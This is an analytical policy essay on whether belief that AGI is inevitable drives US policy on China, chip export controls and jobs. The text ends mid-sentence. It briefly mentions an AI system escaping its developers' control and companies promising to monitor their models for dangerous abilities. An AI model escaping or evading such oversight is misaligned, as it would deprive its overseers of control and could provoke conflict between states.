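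Blumenthal's belief that nobody would pause AI made him dismiss a pause, but he still wanted regulation. Altman had asked at the first hearing for an agency to license the most capable systems, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed their own licensing scheme. A regulator that can refuse a licence can delay or block a system. Leach therefore goes too far in concluding that belief in inevitability left Altman and Blumenthal unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power.

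She also argues that senators adopted these ideas from the industry, but in some of her own examples the senators spoke first. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at the first. Senator Chris Coons's remark about the need for AI that strengthens democracy against the Chinese system, which she quotes, also came at the first hearing. The idea that nobody can stop a technology is old and common, and senators may have held it before the hearings.

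Leach is openly critical of the industry, and she begins her paper by arguing that AI systems only copy human work. She writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but she lists only eight of the 21 witnesses in that category alone. Others with some link to the industry include Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus. She doesn't count how often each assumption appeared or was challenged, and six hearings of one subcommittee are a small part of what Congress does. Her method could not show that a senator who doubted inevitability would have voted differently. Her study is good evidence that these assumptions were in use, and that a powerful senator gave one of them as his reason for dismissing a pause.

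She also notes that industry witnesses seemed to contradict themselves by treating AI as unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stifle it. The two claims are compatible if AI is unstoppable globally but American companies could still lose their lead. Anyone who reasons this way will find the argument about a race with China more persuasive than inevitability alone, because the race gives a reason to oppose regulation at home.

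### Two essays and several manifestos

Company leaders have described the future at greater length in their own writing. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman's is about a thousand words long and confident throughout, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett argues that they persuade in the same four ways:

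- Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei criticises people who talk like prophets, and goes on to imagine a doubled human lifespan.
- Each presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman puts it after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up decades of competing research and investment in three words, "deep learning worked".
- Each admits to risks without letting them change the forecast.
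- Each makes companies like his own seem indispensable while hardly mentioning that they are businesses with investors and competitors.

The second of these bears most directly on inevitability, because a series of ages makes AGI look like something that happens to humanity, when particular companies chose to build it with investors' money. But both essays are less deterministic than Barkett suggests. Altman wrote that the path ahead is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold the last of these. Barkett also relies on Amodei's remark about where humanity was already heading, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". That remark concerns democracy and the rule of law, which Amodei thought AI could help to spread, and he explicitly stopped short of calling even those inevitable.

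Barkett thinks two rivals with different cultures would not have written such similar essays unless something about their position encouraged it. A company that wants to build a transformative technology before there are rules for it benefits from a story in which the technology is coming and its builders are responsible. This is plausible, but two essays are too little evidence to distinguish it from simpler explanations, such as Amodei and Altman having worked together or both needing to raise money. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity, and does not claim to know whether the essays persuaded anyone.

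Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests why such predictions last. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints. What he calls deep hype consists of promises about civilisation in an undefined future, which nobody can check, so investment continues. This description fits predictions of worldwide abundance better than dated forecasts, because anyone will be able to check by March 2028 whether AGI arrived within three years of Klein's interview.

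*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that people who fear AI or criticise the industry can sound equally fatalistic. It compares one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could kill everyone, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate technology, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on AI's present harms, and says that each camp treats AI's course as already fixed. But MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development with an "off switch", and DAIR argues that communities can refuse harmful systems, so neither fits that description. Only Andreessen opposes restraint, and he attacks regulators as a threat to progress, which would make little sense if he thought they were powerless.

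A study that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite gives better evidence that governments share an assumption. In 2022 Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argue that such promises create their own momentum, because governments that announce a revolution have to fund it and then need a return on the money. The four countries still chose different policies, so believing that AI was inevitable did not determine what they did about it.

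### How companies sold a race with China

American companies were warning about China before AGI became a common topic in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins the story in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, Mark Zuckerberg argued to the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. His argument did not depend on AGI.

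AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) finds that companies and their allies used the same argument to oppose antitrust measures and data privacy rules and to seek more government support for AI. They argued that breaking up a large technology company or limiting the data it collects would weaken a national champion. This assumes that the United States stays ahead because of its companies' size and data, which is far from obvious, because competition between companies can also speed up innovation.

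Companies that sell to the military had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Transformer reports that the Defense Department's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and that Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. The day after President Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang later criticised talk of inevitability while at Meta.

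AGI became part of the argument under Biden. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first permanent dominance. Transformer names several sources of these ideas, including Schmidt and two research organisations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The charity Open Philanthropy funded both organisations and, as the article discloses, is also Transformer's main funder, so the author was at least willing to criticise the people who paid for her work. The article says that such beliefs partly drove the chip controls, whereas Buchanan says the controls never needed them as a justification. Both can be true, since an official may want a policy because of AGI and still justify it to colleagues without mentioning AGI. The controls also came a month before ChatGPT, when few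 of those colleagues would have found an argument based on AGI convincing.

Some of the people involved say openly that mentioning China persuades policymakers. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Andreessen says policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China, Responsible Statecraft reports. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argues that experienced lobbyists would not keep using the argument if it failed. Andreessen has an interest in seeming persuasive, and Hashim edits Transformer, which quoted Sacks, so these accounts are not independent evidence. Nobody has compared how officials vote with and without hearing about China.

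Companies and politicians have also used the race to support opposing policies. Amodei has called for tighter export controls on chips so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. Dally, whose company sells the chips, asked senators to weigh national security against preserving the American lead. President Trump kept the language of a race but used it to justify reversing much of Biden's approach. Each position suits the business or party that holds it, which is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the claim that there is a race.

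In their review of academic and policy writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks conclude that the idea spread largely because governments and commentators came to treat AI as a security matter. Critics say the idea exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology companies and defence contractors, and produces the militarisation it warns about. An analysis in The Wire China argues that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. If that is right, it is an important correction, but American companies' lead doesn't prove that China isn't trying to catch up.

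Fear of falling behind in a race can also lead a government to spend on technology that is not close to arriving. In the 1980s the Reagan administration began the Strategic Computing Initiative to seek broad advances in machine intelligence. According to the AI Now Institute, its supporters promised new military abilities and worried that Japan would dominate AI. The government spent about $1 billion, and the institute judges that the programme failed to meet even its own goals. Today's systems do far more than anything that programme produced, so its failure is no reason to expect another.

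### Do the two priorities follow?

Even if AGI is inevitable, the argument that the government should concentrate on beating China depends on three more assumptions. Whoever builds AGI first must gain a lasting advantage, American policy must be able to change who comes first, and the winner must be able to control what it has built.

The RAND study of rivalry multiplied the extra chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating (D) by the value of coming first instead of second (A). It took for granted that somebody would build AGI. If the chance of that is P, a policy that makes America more likely to come first is worth

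P × D × A

before its costs. The following numbers are invented. If P is 0.6, D is 0.1 and A is 100, the policy is worth 6. Becoming certain of AGI raises P to 1 and the value to 10. But if rivals could copy the technology within months and A were only 10, the policy would be worth 1 even to somebody certain of AGI. An official who thinks AGI merely likely but expects a huge prize has a much better reason to race than one who thinks it inevitable and expects a small prize.

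Buchanan himself gives a reason to doubt that being first is enough. In the ChinaTalk interview, he points out that Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War, but Germany used it more effectively at the start of the Second. He fears that American companies will invent the most advanced AI and other countries' armed forces will put it to better use. He therefore separates the competition to build the best models from those to spread them around the world and to adopt them in national security. A lead in computing power only gives a country time, and a country that wastes that time gets "zero points". If he is right, a policy aimed only at reaching AGI first could succeed and still leave the country weaker.

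The argument for making jobs a priority needs different premises, namely that employers will use AI mainly to replace workers rather than make them more productive, and that they will do so faster than new work appears. Altman expects AGI but rejects this argument. In *The Intelligence Age* he wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than people think, and that he did not fear that people would run out of things to do. He compared today's workers to lamplighters, whose trade nobody now misses. The comparison is weak if AGI can also do most of the new jobs, but his view is consistent, and it leaves the government with much less to do.

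Biden's officials had a detailed policy for chips but not for jobs. Inevitability can't explain the difference, because if AGI were certain to arrive and replace workers, a government would have as much reason for firm plans on jobs as on chips. A more likely explanation is that the president could restrict chip exports under existing law, and a few companies make nearly all the chips that matter. Large programmes for workers need money from Congress and agreement about who should pay.

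Belief that AGI is inevitable doesn't explain why other subjects get less attention. A company that owned AGI would have much more market power than any technology company has now, so someone who expects AGI should worry more about competition law. They should also worry more about privacy and civil rights if AI will make more decisions about people's lives. Loss of control becomes more urgent if AGI is certain, since nobody can then avoid the danger by declining to build it. Setting these subjects aside requires the further argument that rules on them would slow American companies down, and that this would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

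Arguments for inevitability also tend to leave out workers' influence over the technology. The AI Now Institute complains that people discussing AGI treat workers as passive recipients of change, even though nurses, for example, know a good deal about how a hospital should use AI. Leach cites an older example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. University of California researchers developed a tomato harvester that helped large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farmworkers sued over the use of public money, many people dismissed the critics as opponents of progress. The farmworkers were asking whether a public university should have paid for the machine, which was a reasonable question even if somebody else would eventually have built one.

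Belief that AGI is inevitable logically removes only the question of whether to build it, and only for someone who is certain. An official who puts the chance of AGI at 90% has nearly as much reason to prepare for it as one who puts it at 100%, but she also has a reason to find out whether an agreement could prevent it. Blumenthal predicted that a pause would not happen, but he did not claim to have tried to arrange one and failed. A senator who doesn't seek a pause because of that prediction won't learn whether it was right.

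## National-security policy that expects AGI

American officials have few plans for AGI's possible effects on jobs, but they and their advisers have written a great deal about its possible effects on national power. Few call AGI inevitable. Most predict only that AI will probably keep improving, and their urgency comes from a separate belief about China. Their proposals range from visas for engineers to a crash programme to build AGI first.

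### Calls for a crash programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing to build AGI in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and wrote that expecting it only requires believing in "straight lines on a graph". He also thought AGI would "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) criticises this claim. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their methods like weapons secrets and to build their largest data centres in the United States instead of the Gulf. He expected the US government to have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

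Most of this policy makes sense even if AGI isn't inevitable. A company with a one in five chance of building AGI has good reason to protect its secrets, because nobody can undo a theft. But the policy does assume that AGI is fairly close, since today's methods would be worth little to a spy if AGI were forty years away.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI its top recommendation, according to the government-technology site MeriTalk. The commission wanted Congress to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give their orders the highest priority. It described AGI as matching or beating people in every cognitive domain, but also as able to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is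 higher because it requires AGI to outperform the best people, not just match most people.

The commission gave little evidence that China was running such a race. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its view that the two countries are "neck and neck", but this referred to emerging technologies in general, where the lead varies by technology. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare". One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, relied on history instead. He told Reuters that countries that are "first to exploit" rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, according to a comment under the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* that reproduced his remarks. But exploiting a technology is different from inventing it, as Buchanan's example of the tank shows.

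The recommendation suited the mood in Washington, where, according to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), both parties wanted to outcompete China and neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. But in the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress took a much smaller step than the one recommended, ordering the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study which technologies could lead to AGI, what rivals are doing about it, and how the armed forces should adopt and control systems more advanced than any that exist, and report by the end of January 2027.

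*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI. The three expect rivals to answer any bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage". A state could disrupt a competitor's training runs with cyberattacks if it saw that competitor approaching superintelligence and, if those attacks failed, bomb the competitor's data centres. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to keep data centres away from cities. They also propose keeping advanced chips and model files from terrorists, and making more chips and drones domestically.

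This deterrent works only if states can stop an AGI project, so anyone who finds it convincing can't also claim that nobody can stop one. It may still fail, because a government would have to know which of a rival's training runs was the dangerous one, and a run spread across many sites would be hard to disable. The government would also have to keep finding and stopping such projects for as long as anybody wanted to start them.

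### What presidents have ordered

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a more cautious forecast. It says that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the drivers of recent progress "show little sign of abating". The drivers it lists are better algorithms, more efficient chips, industry's growing willingness to invest and larger sets of training data. This list supports step 2 better than a line on a graph does, because analysts can check each driver separately.

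Biden ordered agencies to help foreign AI experts come to the United States, to speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and to find the points in the AI supply chain that foreign governments could most easily disrupt. He gave the government's AI Safety Institute 180 days to arrange tests of at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers agreed. The National Security Agency had 120 days to prepare classified tests of whether models could help hackers, and the Energy Department had the same time to prepare tests for nuclear dangers. Biden justified the urgency by citing the risk of "losing ground to strategic competitors". But testing whether a model could help somebody shut down a power station would be worthwhile even if AI never improved again.

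The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by claiming that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It proposes faster permits for data centres, exports of complete American AI systems to allies, ways to check where advanced chips are, and government tests of frontier models for security risks. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, describes the plan as part of a strategy for a decisive race to AGI. This description fits the plan's title better than its contents, because a large ecosystem is valuable without AGI and most of the proposals would help an economy that used only ordinary AI.

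In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to accept outside audits. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the accord appears to have no legal force.

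Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". El Cronista found nothing that gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. Crowell & Moring expects the Force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be by the start of February 2027.

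Trump has told agencies to use the word "superintelligence" for AI in general, so these names don't mean that the government expects superintelligence. Anyone who counts mentions of the word in American policy after September 2026 will greatly overestimate how many officials expect superintelligence.

Trump's reasons for refusing to slow AI down also have little to do with inevitability. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". Hindustan Times reports that he has called warnings about AI a hoax and blamed them on "negative forces". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump rejects a slowdown because he wants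 the technology and worries that rules could destroy its potential, which means he thinks governments can affect it.

### Talking to China

Trump has been more willing to make arrangements with China. At a summit in September, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

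*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the dialogue's purposes. The two governments would promptly warn each other about serious incidents and compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of the technology. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent also said neither country should have illusions about their differences.

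When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told CNBC about the agreement afterwards, but VOA notes that no written statement included it, and an unwritten promise about how armies make decisions is almost impossible to check.

None of these arrangements limits how capable either country's AI may become, but they are still worth having. An attack by an AI system that had escaped its developers' control could look like an attack by a government, and a quick warning might prevent retaliation. Officials who exchange testing methods may also learn more about what the other side is building, and that knowledge matters a great deal in the models of rivalry.

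### What each policy needs to be true

The policies need very different things to be true about AGI.

| Policy | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| A crash programme to build AGI first | Near-certainty that a rival would soon build it anyway, and a lasting first-mover advantage |
| Refusing even to seek an agreement to stop, on the ground that nobody can | Inevitability |
| Threatening to sabotage a rival's project | A fair chance of AGI, and an ability to stop it |
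| Guarding AI companies' secrets | A fair chance of AGI fairly soon, or valuable secrets of any kind |
| The Pentagon's steering committee | A small chance of AGI |
| Testing frontier models | Nothing about AGI |
| Data centres and AI exports | Nothing about AGI |
| The White House Accord and the US-China incident channel | Nothing about AGI |

The case for a crash programme requires near-certainty that China would build AGI even without an American lead to follow. If China would not, an American programme would create the danger that its supporters fear. Even certainty about China wouldn't be enough to justify the programme if coming first brought no lasting advantage.

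### Chip controls, with or without AGI

Chip controls are missing from the table because people disagree about what they need. Buchanan thinks they are sound whether or not AGI arrives.

The Commerce Department limits chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

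1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The first controls, in October 2022, also depended on how fast chips could exchange data with one another. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the resulting chip in China as the H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test and restricted any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek could already get H800s, and it used about 2,000 of them to train the model behind its international success in January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the official reason for the 2023 rules was that such chips were "critical for military advantage", a reason that doesn't depend on AGI.

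In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended export controls to most of the world and to the weights of some of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, which left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this uncertainty lasted a year and that it is unclear how many chips the subsidiaries received in that time. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance confirming that they needed licences, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Data centres could keep the chips they already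 had.

Meanwhile, the administration had loosened the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000. That limit is more than four times the 2023 threshold, and Nvidia's H200 falls below it. Exporters must show that the sales will not make American customers wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. China may receive at most half as many of any chip as American users have received.

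The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owned in Malaysia.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power in data centres they didn't own. The Standard's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule against this. The rule aims to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to "train advanced SI models" (SI is the new official abbreviation for AI), according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

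The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

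The limit is low enough to hamper training but not ordinary use. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of the 8-bit speed given above, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to do that many. A company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres and run models for customers, but training a large model that way would be awkward.

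No single view of the Chinese threat easily explains both 2026 rules. The administration may let Chinese companies buy hundreds of thousands of H200s at home, yet it requires a licence before they can rent more than about 750 in Malaysia. On the day of the November rule, Trump said that selling China less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The government has also used export controls for bargaining, and officials would be unlikely to trade such controls away if they thought the controls would decide who owned AGI. After a trade truce with China, it suspended a related rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies from November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

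### Whether the controls work

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave some of the best evidence that the controls hurt when he said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company and money never had been. But a contributor to The Cipher Brief writes that America's lead in frontier models has shrunk from over a year to two or three months despite the controls. ChinaTalk estimated the lead at six to seven months.

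Neither figure shows how large the lead would have been without controls. Developers who learn from American models can also stay close behind with fewer chips. And some chips have got past the controls throughout. Johnson mentions reports that Megaspeed, a company under investigation in Washington, was involved in $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached China. A small lead is therefore poor evidence that well-enforced controls would fail, though it is better evidence that the United States will struggle to enforce them well.

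The drawbacks of the export controls are easier to see. In 2025 Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the US government restricted a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Friendly countries have to apply for licences and investigate their own customers. The controls also help Chinese chipmakers by weakening their strongest competitor in China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese government project had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips, though it had not yet made a working chip.

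Whether the controls make sense without AGI depends on how these costs compare with the benefits. Let M be their security benefit if AGI never arrives, and C their total cost. Let B be the extra benefit if AGI arrives while China still depends on foreign chips, and p the chance of that. The controls are worth having if

M + pB > C

Buchanan claims that M alone exceeds C. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that M is 1, C is 3 and B is 10. Then p has to be more than 20%, which is a fair chance of AGI but far from inevitability.

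The chance p also depends on timing. Somebody who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2050, and expects China to make good chips by 2035, should put p at almost zero. Controls that slow China for ten years and then leave it self-sufficient are a good policy if AGI arrives in five years and may be a bad one if it arrives in fifteen. A forecast that AGI is close could therefore justify chip controls, but the claim that AGI is inevitable can't, because it doesn't include a date.

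Buchanan may still be right that the controls are worth having for military reasons alone. But M is smaller than it looks, because many military uses need few chips. A country that can't get enough chips to train the largest models may still get enough to simulate a warhead or guide a drone. The controls mainly restrain attempts to build the most capable AI, because those need the most computing power. Without AGI, the controls are therefore justified only if the most capable AI has great military value before it reaches AGI. The hacking incidents of 2026 make that fairly likely.

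### Whether China is racing to AGI

The case for a crash programme to build AGI assumes that a rival would build it anyway. Several Chinese companies want to build it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that AGI is the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the arrival of AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate aim. Like American executives, both men have a motive to say such things, because they want to impress investors and recruits.

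The Chinese government focuses more on using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from factories to health care. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo did call for attention to what is officially translated as "artificial general intelligence", but the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot.

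Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress" because of the government's priorities and constraints on the industry. If Chinese companies concentrate on cheap, widely used AI because they can't get enough chips, their products reflect what they can build with the chips they have, and looser chip controls might change what they try to build.

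The Cipher Brief's contributor cites figures to show that China is better at spreading AI. ByteDance's chatbot has more than 100 million daily users. People have downloaded Alibaba's open models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 variants of them. Zhipu earns more than 60% of its revenue by installing AI for businesses, and China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. These figures are good evidence that Chinese companies are spreading applied AI quickly, but not that they have no interest in AGI. OpenAI also has a very popular chatbot and many business customers, and it is still pursuing AGI.

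Public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the state mainly wants AI to strengthen its industry and armed forces. Nobody has published good evidence of a Chinese government programme like the one the American commission proposed. One could exist in secret, though its data centres would be hard to hide. If the United States announced a crash programme in response to a Chinese one that may not exist, that could persuade Beijing to start one. Fear of a German atomic bomb started a similar race, though Germany had barely entered it.

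### Planning for something that may not come

Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, thinks that predictions of AGI are distorting security planning. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", partly because computers don't care about anything and so can't supply the judgement that command in war requires. This is a weak reason for such a confident forecast, because a machine that cares about nothing could still find the flaws in an enemy's networks faster than any person, and planners have to worry about that capability.

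Lindsay also finds contradictions in a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. They predict that leaders will be unable to trust even their best intelligence, and also that machines will kill with little uncertainty. Lindsay argues that anything follows from a contradiction, so such writers can predict whatever they like. But these two predictions can both be true, because a missile can precisely hit a target that was chosen using a forged report.

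Lindsay is more persuasive about ordinary mistakes. Commanders who overrate their AI might start a war it can't win for them. Armed forces might buy software instead of training people. A collapse in AI investment might damage security more than any superintelligence. He points out that defence contractors gain from fear of a Chinese breakthrough, while AI companies gain from both fear and hope. These mistakes become more likely if officials treat AGI as certain, because they have less reason to keep an alternative ready.

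Another criticism is that the race to invent AI is the wrong one, because countries gain power by adopting it. The Cipher Brief's contributor says that the American armed forces can take more than a year to certify a model. If so, a model that enters service today was new a year ago, and Chinese developers, who are six months behind, had an equally good one six months ago. A six-month American lead then gives no advantage on the battlefield unless the Pentagon certifies models faster or China's armed forces are just as slow.

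This criticism assumes that AI improves gradually, with no threshold beyond which the leader wins outright. Aschenbrenner expects such a threshold, because AI that could do AI research might turn a lead of months into a lead of several generations. If he is right, adoption matters much less. But as Katzke and Futerman argue, such a jump would also make the race most dangerous.

Defenders of planning for AGI reply that ignoring it would be riskier than preparing for it. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND argued that AGI was uncertain but plausible, and that governments should prepare for the problems it could bring. These include sudden new weapons, shifts in power between countries and amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or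 China might gain or lose power through AGI. Most advocates of a race to AGI leave out the possibility of losing power.

How far this reply goes depends on the price of the preparation. Suppose that AGI would bring harm worth $1 trillion, that a set of tests and plans would prevent a tenth of it, and that the chance of AGI in a given year is 1%. The expected benefit that year is

0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

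so preparations that cost less than $1 billion a year are worth it, even for somebody who thinks AGI unlikely. A crash programme that cost $100 billion a year and prevented the same tenth would break even only if AGI were certain to arrive that year. The figures are invented, and a harm much greater than $1 trillion would justify spending more. But they show why the defenders' reply supports a steering committee or a testing programme much better than it supports a Manhattan Project. Anyone who wants the expensive programme has to show that it would prevent far more harm than the cheap ones, after subtracting whatever harm it does by speeding up the race.

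## Labour-market policy that expects AGI

A government that expects AGI to take people's jobs can respond in two ways. It can cushion workers against the loss by retraining them, paying them an income or giving them a share of the profits. Or it can use taxes, research money, public purchasing and workers' bargaining rights to steer companies towards AI that makes workers more productive (augmentation) rather than AI that replaces them (automation). Unlike cushioning, steering is worth trying only if policy can change how companies use AI.

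AGI could be inevitable without replacing most workers. A country could have AGI and still require its judges and teachers to be human. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think that AGI and the replacement of most workers are both unavoidable. If they are right, a government can do little except help the workers who are replaced. Most politicians are less certain, and their bills combine this kind of help with limits on replacing workers, often without making clear which outcome the bills are meant for.

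### Wages when machines can do most tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as machines take over more kinds of work. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, a stricter standard than "almost any cognitive task". They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of figures needs hardly any, while walking on two legs over uneven ground needs a great deal. As computing power grows, machines can do every task up to a higher point in this ranking.

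In the model, tasks are complements, which means doing more of one helps little unless the others keep up. If software writes a hospital's letters instantly, the hospital can treat more patients only if it has enough nurses, so an hour of a nurse's time becomes more valuable. Automation can therefore raise wages, but people who lose tasks to machines also crowd into the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down.

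Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units such that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Labour earns more than capital as long as

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

Korinek and Suh start with a ratio of capital to labour (K/L) of 4.6, so this holds until machines can do about 82% of tasks. Beyond that point, too few tasks need people to occupy every worker, so some workers do the same tasks as machines and earn only what a machine would. The following figures use the model's formulas and starting values, and hold the amount of capital fixed.

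| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 61% (starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 |

In one example, output rises by 31% and the wage falls by 64% even though machines still can't do 18% of tasks, so a collapse in wages doesn't require AGI. It may also come with little warning. In another example, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%. Healthy wages today are therefore weak evidence about wages after much more automation.

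In reality capital would not stay fixed. Automation makes investment more profitable, and the extra machines make the remaining human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Suppose that machines never learn to do everything, and that the share of tasks left to people shrinks by r a year. With the paper's values, long-run wage growth is

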